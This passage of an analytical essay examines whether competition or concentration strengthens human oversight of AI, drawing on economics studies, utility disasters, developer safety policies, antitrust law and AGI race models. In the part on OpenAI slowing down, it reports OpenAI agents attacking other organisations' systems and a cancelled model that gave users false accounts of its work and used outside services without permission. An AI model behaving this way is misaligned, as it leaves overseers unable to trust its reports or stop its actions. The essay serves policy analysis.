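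*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The reactors that were sold became safer and generated more electricity. The unsafe events it counted included emergency shutdowns, fires and serious action by the regulator. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, as Hausman explained in an LSE article (2014).

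One explanation is that an unsafe reactor is expensive for its owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses $960,000 in sales for every day that a fault keeps it closed. Supporters of the sales had predicted that companies would work hard to avoid such closures, according to Hausman's 2011 draft.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the effect of the sales on emergency shutdowns and found it much smaller and less statistically significant after correcting several problems with the data and methods. The evidence that the sales did no measurable harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved safety.

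The sales are also an imperfect test of competition. They exposed reactors to market prices, but companies that specialised in nuclear power bought many of them, so ownership became more concentrated. Federal inspectors also continued to work at every plant, while no comparable inspectors work permanently inside AI developers.

Emergency shutdowns also provide little evidence about protection against a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years. A company that prevents ordinary faults earns more within weeks, but it may never earn anything from building a higher sea wall. AI developers have a similar reason to fix errors that interrupt their service, but less reason to pay people to look for a danger that may never appear.

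### Managers protected from takeovers

None of these studies tracks what managers do with the slack they gain when pressure eases. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) came closer. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same state owned by protected and unprotected companies.

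Protected companies paid higher wages, especially to white-collar workers. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions, as Hicks expected, and did little to expand their companies.

These laws reduced pressure from investors, not from rival sellers. Giroud and Mueller (2010) considered both kinds of pressure in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* and found that the laws reduced operating performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. Slack therefore seems to appear mainly when a company faces little pressure from either rivals or investors.

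The factories that stayed open are some evidence that a manager who likes a quiet life would keep an existing review department. But neither study measured safety, so they don't show whether the department's reviewers would still do their work.

### Two utilities that neglected safety

Official inquiries into two accidents show that a company sheltered from competition can badly neglect its safeguards. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has a monopoly on supplying gas in much of northern and central California. In September 2010 one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

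After the explosion, PG&E's staff took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found in 2011 that a section of the pipe had had a defective weld since 1956. PG&E's records described the section as seamless, and the company had chosen an inspection method that could not detect faulty seams. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only an AI system's own summary of a loan application cannot tell whether the summary omits or misstates something.

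PG&E could have paid for better inspections. Auditors working for California's utility regulator found that between 1999 and 2010, its gas transmission business took in $430 million more than it needed to earn its permitted return. Regulators usually set a utility's prices several years ahead, and the company can keep what it saves before the next review. This gives it a reason to cut costs, although Alchian and Kessel argued that a limit on profits removes that reason.

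The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a monopoly on supplying households in and around Tokyo when a tsunami struck its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, above the roughly 6 metres that the plant's defences were designed for. TEPCO ordered more study and did not build higher defences.

In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade". It found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulators had come to protect the industry they were supposed to supervise. The commission also found that as nuclear power became less profitable, TEPCO put more weight on cutting costs at the expense of safety.

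These cases show that a monopoly can neglect safety, but not that it is more likely to do so than a competitive firm. Investigators study companies that have had disasters, so monopolies that avoided them are left out. TEPCO had also begun to face some competition for large business customers. Still, both companies had customers who could not leave, and neither used that security to fix a danger that its own engineers or inspectors could have found. The companies' influence over regulators may be the closest parallel to a dominant AI developer, as in Hadshar's story of Apex AI.

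### Experiments on competition and moral behaviour

Laboratory experiments can isolate competition from other differences between industries, but their results depend heavily on how researchers design them. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition and moral behavior* by inviting research teams to design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They received 95 designs, chose 45 at random and randomly assigned 18,123 people to those experiments.

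On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of moral behaviour to about the 47th. The true effect varied a good deal between designs, by about 1.6 times the average standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might throw off a single experiment's estimate. A team that ran only one of these experiments could easily have concluded that competition was very harmful, or that it had no effect.

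The participants were individuals taking part online for small sums, so the average is weak evidence about how a company would behave if its survival were at stake. The variation may be more informative, because it suggests that the effect of competition on conduct depends on the details of the situation and that no single number describes it. Economic theory gives some reasons. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. A manager may have such a reaction when deciding whether to lie to a patient, but probably not when deciding whether reviewers should have 72 seconds or 20 minutes per file.

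### What buyers can see and what they want

The hospital studies suggest that price competition weakens safeguards that buyers cannot see, while competition strengthens those they can see. The table compares this rule with the other cases.

| Safeguard | Could sellers compete on price? | Could buyers judge the safeguard? | Did buyers want it? | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
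| Heart attack care in the 1990s | Yes | Hardly | Yes | It got worse |
| Emergency care after 2006 | No | Partly | Yes | It improved or stayed the same |
| Emissions tests | No | Yes | No | They became more lenient |
| Bank capital | Yes | Partly | Insured depositors had little reason to | It fell, in Keeley's study |
| Reactor safety | Yes | No | Yes, but they could not choose a reactor | It improved or stayed the same |

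Emissions tests are an exception to the rule. The price was fixed and drivers could see the result, yet competition weakened the safeguard because most drivers wanted their cars to pass. The people who breathed the exhaust were not the garages' customers. Competition gives buyers more of what they want, so it helps a safeguard only if buyers want that safeguard. Competition's effect on clean technology likewise depended on car buyers' attitudes.

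Nuclear reactors don't fit the pattern either. People who buy electricity can't tell which plant it came from, and producers compete largely on price. Yet safety did not measurably decline, apparently because owners lose money when an unsafe reactor closes, even if customers don't know why it closed.

Even the hospital studies support the rule less firmly than they seem to. The 2006 reform fixed prices and gave patients more information at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. Gaynor and colleagues also found that competition had no effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. Patients could look up both figures, so both should have improved if the rule held. Gaynor and colleagues suggest that waiting times had already fallen substantially by then and that MRSA also depends on what happens outside hospitals.

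A better rule would depend on whether the safeguard earns or saves money for the firm that pays for it. Visibility matters because buyers can reward only what they can see, but a firm can also gain from a hidden safeguard that keeps its plant running, and it can lose customers over a visible one they find a nuisance. This rule fits every row of the table, though with so few cases other explanations could too. It is also close to Spence's point that a monopolist provides quality only as far as the marginal buyer will pay for it, so it applies to firms with and without rivals.

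### Where human oversight of AI falls

Most human oversight of AI resembles heart attack care in the 1990s in that customers can't easily judge its quality. A bank buying an AI model can compare prices, speed and test scores, but it can't easily find out how many hours the developer's staff spent looking for dangerous behaviour. A family applying for a loan sees the decision but doesn't know whether anyone read the file. Developers and banks also compete on price, as hospitals did then.

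Customers can see and want some kinds of oversight, such as a control that lets a hospital's doctors overrule an AI system. More competition between developers would probably strengthen this kind of oversight, as competition between hospitals may have improved care for broken hips.

Customers can see other kinds of oversight but don't want them, as with emissions tests. Suppose an AI coding agent stops 40 times a day to ask a programmer for permission, and a rival's agent stops five times. Many programmers would prefer the second, even if the extra questions sometimes prevent damage to other people's systems. Competition would then push developers to remove the questions. Telling customers more about the agents would not help, because they already know about the questions and prefer fewer interruptions.

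A safeguard that is hard to fake may matter more than the number of competitors. In New York, the stricter rule on self-checks nearly eliminated the effect of rivals on newer cars, although the garages had as many competitors as before. Yin and colleagues' planted errors could do something similar for AI. If an inspector secretly placed false payslips in a bank's loan files and published the share that reviewers caught, a bank whose reviewers signed without checking would score poorly, however many reviewers it employed.

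The choice of what to publish matters, as the waiting times of the 1990s showed. If a regulator published only the number of reviewers at each bank, banks would compete on that number and could still cut the time each reviewer spent on a file.

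## What AI developers have done under competition

Only a few companies build leading AI models, and few of them have been through a large change in competition. Their record can show that a rich developer sometimes weakens its checks, or that one with close rivals sometimes holds a product back, but there are too few cases to estimate how often either happens. The effect of competition is also hard to isolate, because safety incidents, politics and technology were often changing at the same time.

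### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google comes closest to a before-and-after test of competition's effects. A federal judge found in 2024 that it had handled almost 90 percent of American searches in 2020. By 2020, its researchers had built a chatbot called Meena, and two of them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted people outside the company to try it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives refused more than once, at least once citing Google's safety and fairness standards. Both researchers left in 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

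OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. But in January 2023, the New York Times described an internal Google presentation that laid out plans to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, speed up ethics reviews through a "Green Lane", and "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

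Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who ran the team that reviewed AI products, had overruled team members who thought Bard was not ready. One employee had found that its advice on scuba diving could get people killed. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had reported the risks to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental release with extra safeguards.

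Google's reviewers still had information about the risks, but they had less time under the Green Lane, and their managers set aside their judgement on Bard. Neither change would have shown up in a count of reviewers.

Google hurried its reviews once a serious rival appeared, even though it still handled about 90 percent of searches and its parent company, Alphabet, had made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022. A concentration index for the search market would have been almost the same in November and in March, so it would not have predicted the change.

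### Other explanations for Google's caution

Google may have held back its chatbot mainly to protect its advertising revenue. Suppose a search earns Google 2 cents and a chatbot answer earns nothing. While Google has no rival, releasing a chatbot costs it 2 cents for every question that users move from search to the chatbot. Once users can take those questions to ChatGPT, Google loses the 2 cents even if it holds back its own chatbot, so it no longer has this reason to wait. This is Arrow's replacement effect, and it would explain why Google was cautious and then suddenly stopped being so, even if nobody there cared about safety.

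Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people would use a chatbot that often made things up. A product that had seemed too unreliable for the public in 2021 may therefore have looked acceptable in 2023. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm may likewise wait for its rival to release first and see what happens.

Dean's explanation gives more support to the case for concentration. Google had a valuable reputation to lose, as Keeley's banks had valuable charters, while OpenAI was much smaller and had less at stake. Google's managers had another reason to avoid a scandal because the American government had sued the company over its search monopoly in 2020.

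Google's dominance did not reliably protect its internal critics. In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected and was soon out of the company. Google said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her.

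The Google case is better evidence that a new rival can weaken review than that Google's dominance had made its review strong. Before ChatGPT, Google mostly kept a product off the market, possibly for purely commercial reasons.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI said it worried that a late race to build such AI would leave no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

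OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a rival and help it would end the race if the two projects were the only competitors, but if there were five, it would leave four. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve help, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the promise. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025. By then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could arrive as early as 2026, and OpenAI went on competing with Anthropic.

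OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, bars it from releasing a model with dangerous capabilities until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to loosen this rule if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, writing that "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Critics still objected to the clause, Fortune (2025) reported.

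The more rivals OpenAI has, the more likely it is to be able to use this clause. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of releasing such a system in a given year. The chance that the clause applies is then zero with no rivals, 10 percent with one, about 34 percent with four (1 − 0.9⁴), and about 65 percent with ten. Small rivals count as much as large ones, so a developer with 70 percent of sales and ten tiny competitors would be more likely to be able to use such a clause than one of two equal firms.

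The people who would apply the clause also feel the pressure to compete. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

It is unclear whether the clause still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it told reporters that the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI then set new requirements that vary with the level of risk.

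A 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were moving ahead quickly. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

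Anthropic's policy thus includes a version of the case for concentration, since the company promises to delay only if it is in the lead. The promise depends on Anthropic's lead, not its market share, which fits the race models by Armstrong and colleagues. But it may rarely apply in a close race. If three developers each have a one-in-three chance of being ahead, none can conclude that it is probably the leader, so all three could sincerely make Anthropic's promise and never slow down.

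### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 although it had close rivals. In August it announced a slower pace of development after its AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face and others, TechSpot reported. It also delayed the release of a new model, Astra, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. By the time of the August announcement, OpenAI had suspended its largest reinforcement learning run and had not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek.

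OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and later that month cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. The new model could complete more long tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It gave users false accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission, even using outside services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

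Both faults weaken human oversight, because a person can't check an agent's work without a truthful record of it, and can't stop an action that the agent never asked about. OpenAI's staff found both faults before the release and managers acted on the findings, so the review worked despite close competition, at least in this case.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have been fairly cheap. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before. Customers could keep buying those models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improvement than OpenAI had planned. If the better model would have added 5 percent to sales of $3 billion a month, the delay cost about $150 million.

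Customers also had their own reasons to avoid the cancelled model. A company that asks an agent to fix a billing program doesn't want it to contact outside services without permission and then report that it hasn't. OpenAI might have lost business by selling such a model, so this oversight was partly in its commercial interest. A fault that harmed only people other than customers would be a harder test of whether a developer maintains oversight when it has no such incentive.

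Public pressure had also grown. Just over a week before the August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, according to TechSpot. The day after the cancellation, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

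OpenAI had strong rivals both when its executives dismissed the warnings and when they cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition can't easily explain why they acted differently. A more likely reason is that the attacks had made the danger visible, and OpenAI could now expect to bear more of the consequences of another failure.

Patient investors may also have helped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Altman's remark suggests that he expected public shareholders to make caution harder, much as Alchian and Kessel would predict. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with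 the events of August and September.

### The White House Accord

If every leading developer slowed down or paid for the same checks, none would fall behind the others. A few companies could then have some of a dominant firm's freedom from competitive pressure without merging. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Donald Trump.

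Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text of the Accord, which describes four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should make sure that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor should check it too, and an independent board committee should receive the results.

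These are forms of human oversight, and a company that adopted all four in earnest would probably be safer. But the signatories only "believe each company should implement" them. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the government committee that reviews foreign investment, criticises this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee could accept a company's promises only if they were effective, verifiable and enforceable. He notes that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise.

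The text contains no penalties for companies that ignore it, no limit on the speed of development, and no duty to publish audit results. It mentions possible future laws but does not commit anyone to support them. It also does not cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose best model was only about three months behind the best closed models in December.

The phrase "partner with an independent external auditor" also suggests that each company would choose its own auditor. Auditors could then become lenient to keep their clients, as New York's garages seem to have done. A government body could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a common fund.

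Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for rivals to keep a promise like this one. The companies trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them keep the promise, a company that keeps it loses little if others don't, a company that breaks it gains little, and everyone suffers if everyone breaks it. The Accord does well only on the third condition. A company that kept it alone would lose little more than the cost of some staff and an auditor, whereas a promise to delay new models would put far more at risk.

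Better safety work can make a race faster. Gan estimates that making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 63 percent if developers kept moving at the same speed. But they would speed up because development would be less dangerous, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. In the same model, a rule on speed that applied to all developers would lower the chance to 6 percent.

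Martin argues that developers will move money and computing power to safety only when an extra dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on making models more capable. They don't have monopoly profits to pay for safety instead. He reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so the company spent about $2.74 for every dollar it took in.

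Some people were more hopeful about the Accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The Accord creates a regular meeting where developers could agree on something stronger, but competition law limits what they can agree on.

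### What competition law permits

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits for competition.

If three developers agree on a common test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, their agreement resembles a technical standard, and each company can still release any model at any time. The Justice Department applies the rule of reason to many joint research and standards projects, according to guidance that Gan cites. If the three agree instead to release nothing new for six months, customers lose the better models and the competition that would have produced them. A court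 could treat that as an agreement to cut output.

An agreement between AI developers to limit competition might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court held that competition law doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition is itself harmful. Developers who said they had to stop competing to stay safe would be making much the same argument.

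Competition authorities have reason to distrust agreements among AI developers on a common standard. German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, and AI developers could similarly agree on a standard that none of them would exceed.

A company may still slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that limits the speed of development for all of them, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. If Congress passes such a law, the companies can obey it without any agreement among themselves. A monopolist has more legal room for caution than an oligopoly, because it could delay its next model by a year without agreeing with anyone, while three developers who arranged the same delay might end up in court.

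In September 2026, Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been talking already. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the Accord could mean federal officials would tolerate such talks, but he considers this unclear.

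Private plaintiffs could sue even if federal officials did not. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar statements are weak evidence by themselves, because the Supreme Court has held that parallel behaviour is not enough to suggest a conspiracy. Private meetings could give the subscribers stronger evidence. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the Accord's promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" might also raise antitrust concerns.

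Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose an illegal delay deprived 30 million subscribers of an improvement worth $2 a month for six months. The subscribers would have lost $360 million, and the companies would owe $1.08 billion. Even a small chance of losing such a case could lead a developer's lawyers to advise against a useful safety agreement.

*AI & Antitrust*, published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' answers to a question about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could separate shared tests and reports of dangerous behaviour, which look fairly safe legally, from agreements on release dates or computing power, which look risky. It would help most with agreements that reduce the cost of oversight. It would help least with a common rule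 on speed, the kind of agreement Gan's model supports, because such a rule is closer to a cut in output. A rule of that kind would probably have to come from a government.

### Companies that use AI

Agreements between AI developers would not directly relieve competition among the banks, insurers and hospitals that use their models. If weaker competition protected human oversight in those industries, companies with larger market shares should review automated decisions more carefully. Two large American health insurers show that size alone does not ensure careful review.

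In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. The reviews took about 100 hours in all, whereas spending 20 minutes on each would have taken 100,000 hours. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that patients had already received the treatment.

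UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep actual stays within 3 percent of the prediction, and later within 1 percent, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. UnitedHealth said the prediction was only a guide. But employees with such a narrow target had little authority to disagree with the algorithm, much like the nurses in Vipra and Korinek's account who faced penalties for overriding one.

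Neither case compares a dominant insurer with one under more pressure, and journalists have more reason to investigate large companies than small ones. American health insurance would allow a better comparison, because the same insurer can have most of the customers in one county and few in the next. Researchers could measure how long the insurer's staff spend on each automated recommendation in each county and how often they overrule it. To isolate the effect of competition, they would have to account for differences in patients and local rules, and for insurers that use one national review centre for every county.

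## Whether a dominant state would have more room for oversight

If the American government merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory into one national project, the project would have no serious rival at home. By the argument from slack, it would then have room for careful human oversight. But it would still have rivals in China, where Moonshot's best model was about three months behind in December 2026. The merged project could add about three months of review to a new model, but not a year, and still release it first.

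The merger would still bring some relief. If the leading American developer was three weeks ahead of its nearest American rival and three months ahead of its nearest foreign one, merging the two American developers would lengthen the lead from three weeks to three months. But the race would continue between states, and a government that fears for its country's independence may take larger risks to avoid coming second than a company that fears losing customers.

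### What a national lead could buy

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI argue that a lead would make caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that democracies with a clear lead might use some of it to learn how their models work internally before building much more powerful ones. He thought a lead of one or two years could be enough, and that limits on chip exports to China could provide it.

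Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want the lead for military reasons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". Some official bodies agree. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

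Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI*, but they explain that its supporters expect time to be most valuable near the end of the race because safety researchers can then study the systems that matter most and use them to help with the research.

Whether a lead gives a country more time for oversight depends largely on how the country got it. Keeping chips from a rival takes up none of the country's own time. But if the country gets nine months ahead by skipping nine months of testing, and then uses the lead for testing, it gains only if the later testing is more useful than the testing it skipped.

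### Sabotage, theft and war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Other states would have a reason to interfere before the project finished, because the AI would endanger every state if its makers lost control of it and would let its makers dominate everyone else if they kept control.

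Hendrycks and colleagues point to precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so they are better evidence that leaders would consider sabotage than that they would carry it out.

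The threat of sabotage makes it dangerous for a leader to use its lead for a long pause. If a project faces a 5 percent chance of a successful attack each month, the chance of at least one during a six-month pause is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent. Theft can also end a lead suddenly. If spies copy the leader's model four months into a ten-month pause, the rival catches up and the leader has to decide whether to continue the pause.

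Katzke and Futerman use the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage that could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If so, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its adversaries didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. Adversaries would believe they could win only if the race was close, so a comfortable lead might provoke an attack just when the leader hoped to slow down.

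Threats of sabotage could also encourage oversight. If each side could watch the other's data centres and would disable any project that moved too fast, the threat would restrain both sides as a common rule would. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their data centres more transparent and to state clearly how they would escalate. But a government that feared an attack might instead hide its project and speed it up, and the secrecy would keep out independent reviewers.

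### When the danger cancels out

Supporters of racing usually see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is better for it whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are large enough to make mutual restraint the best outcome for both sides. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each state would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and the main problem would be checking that neither was cheating.

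In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan shows how two states could race even if both expected to lose by it. Let V be the value of AGI to the first state that deploys it, I the cost of deploying it, and q the probability that it is safe. If it isn't safe, each state loses D. The state that deploys first expects

qV − (1 − q)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − q)D. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out, as it did for firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, so going first is better whenever qV is larger than I, however large D is.

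Suppose V = 100, I = 10, q = 0.8 and D = 1,000. Going first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and coming second is worth −200. Each state would therefore rush to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. With these numbers, a state with a rival deploys if V is above 12.5, while a state without one deploys only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

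This model supports the claim that a lead makes a state more careful, if the lead is long enough and the state can verify it. If reliable inspections show that no rival can deploy for a long time, the leader can wait until deployment has a positive value, which in the example requires a 92 percent chance that the AI is safe. Tan assumes that safety research raises this chance, q, quickly at first and then more slowly, following q = 1 − e^(−λt) after t years. If λ is 0.8, getting from 80 to 92 percent takes about 13 months. A three-month lead gets the state only to 84 percent, where deployment is still worth −90, and the state would deploy anyway once its rival caught up.

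Near the end of the race, a state that learns through inspections that its rival is about to deploy may also rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore suggests combining inspections with an agreement to share the benefits. In the example, the two states would wait as long as is best for them jointly only if the loser received about 49 percent of the benefits. A winner would probably be reluctant to hand over that much.

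The danger no longer cancels out if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, it values second place at −300 instead of −200. It then has even more reason to hurry, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger that reason. If the state thought its rival's AI had a 90 percent chance of being safe, it would value second place at −100 and let the rival go first.

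Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a state dominate the others completely, and if it didn't, states would have less to fear from coming second. Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose beforehand whether to race, and mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

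### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a merger of Western developers to reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and a government could restrain separate developers through regulation instead. Separate developers also have some reasons to be careful. They can look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

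A merger has a less certain effect on the race with China. Pooling computing power could speed up American development and give the United States more time to slow down later. But China might pool its resources in response. If the United States were three months ahead and pooling saved it six months, while China saved seven, the American lead would shrink to two months. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try harder to steal its models, or might even blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

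Politics could also stop a government from using its lead for safety. Forethought notes that if leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead. Managers face a similar constraint when they have slack but shareholders won't let them spend it on reviewers.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, partly because it would remove the rival developers who might detect secret loyalties. The merged project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker. The government could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but the project could later abandon these rules without losing customers to a rival.

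They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear. Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. This depends partly on their views that misaligned AI is less than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, that regulation could control much of the racing at home, and that China would respond to a merger by speeding up. Someone who thought misalignment much more likely, and China too short of chips to keep up, could reasonably favour one project.

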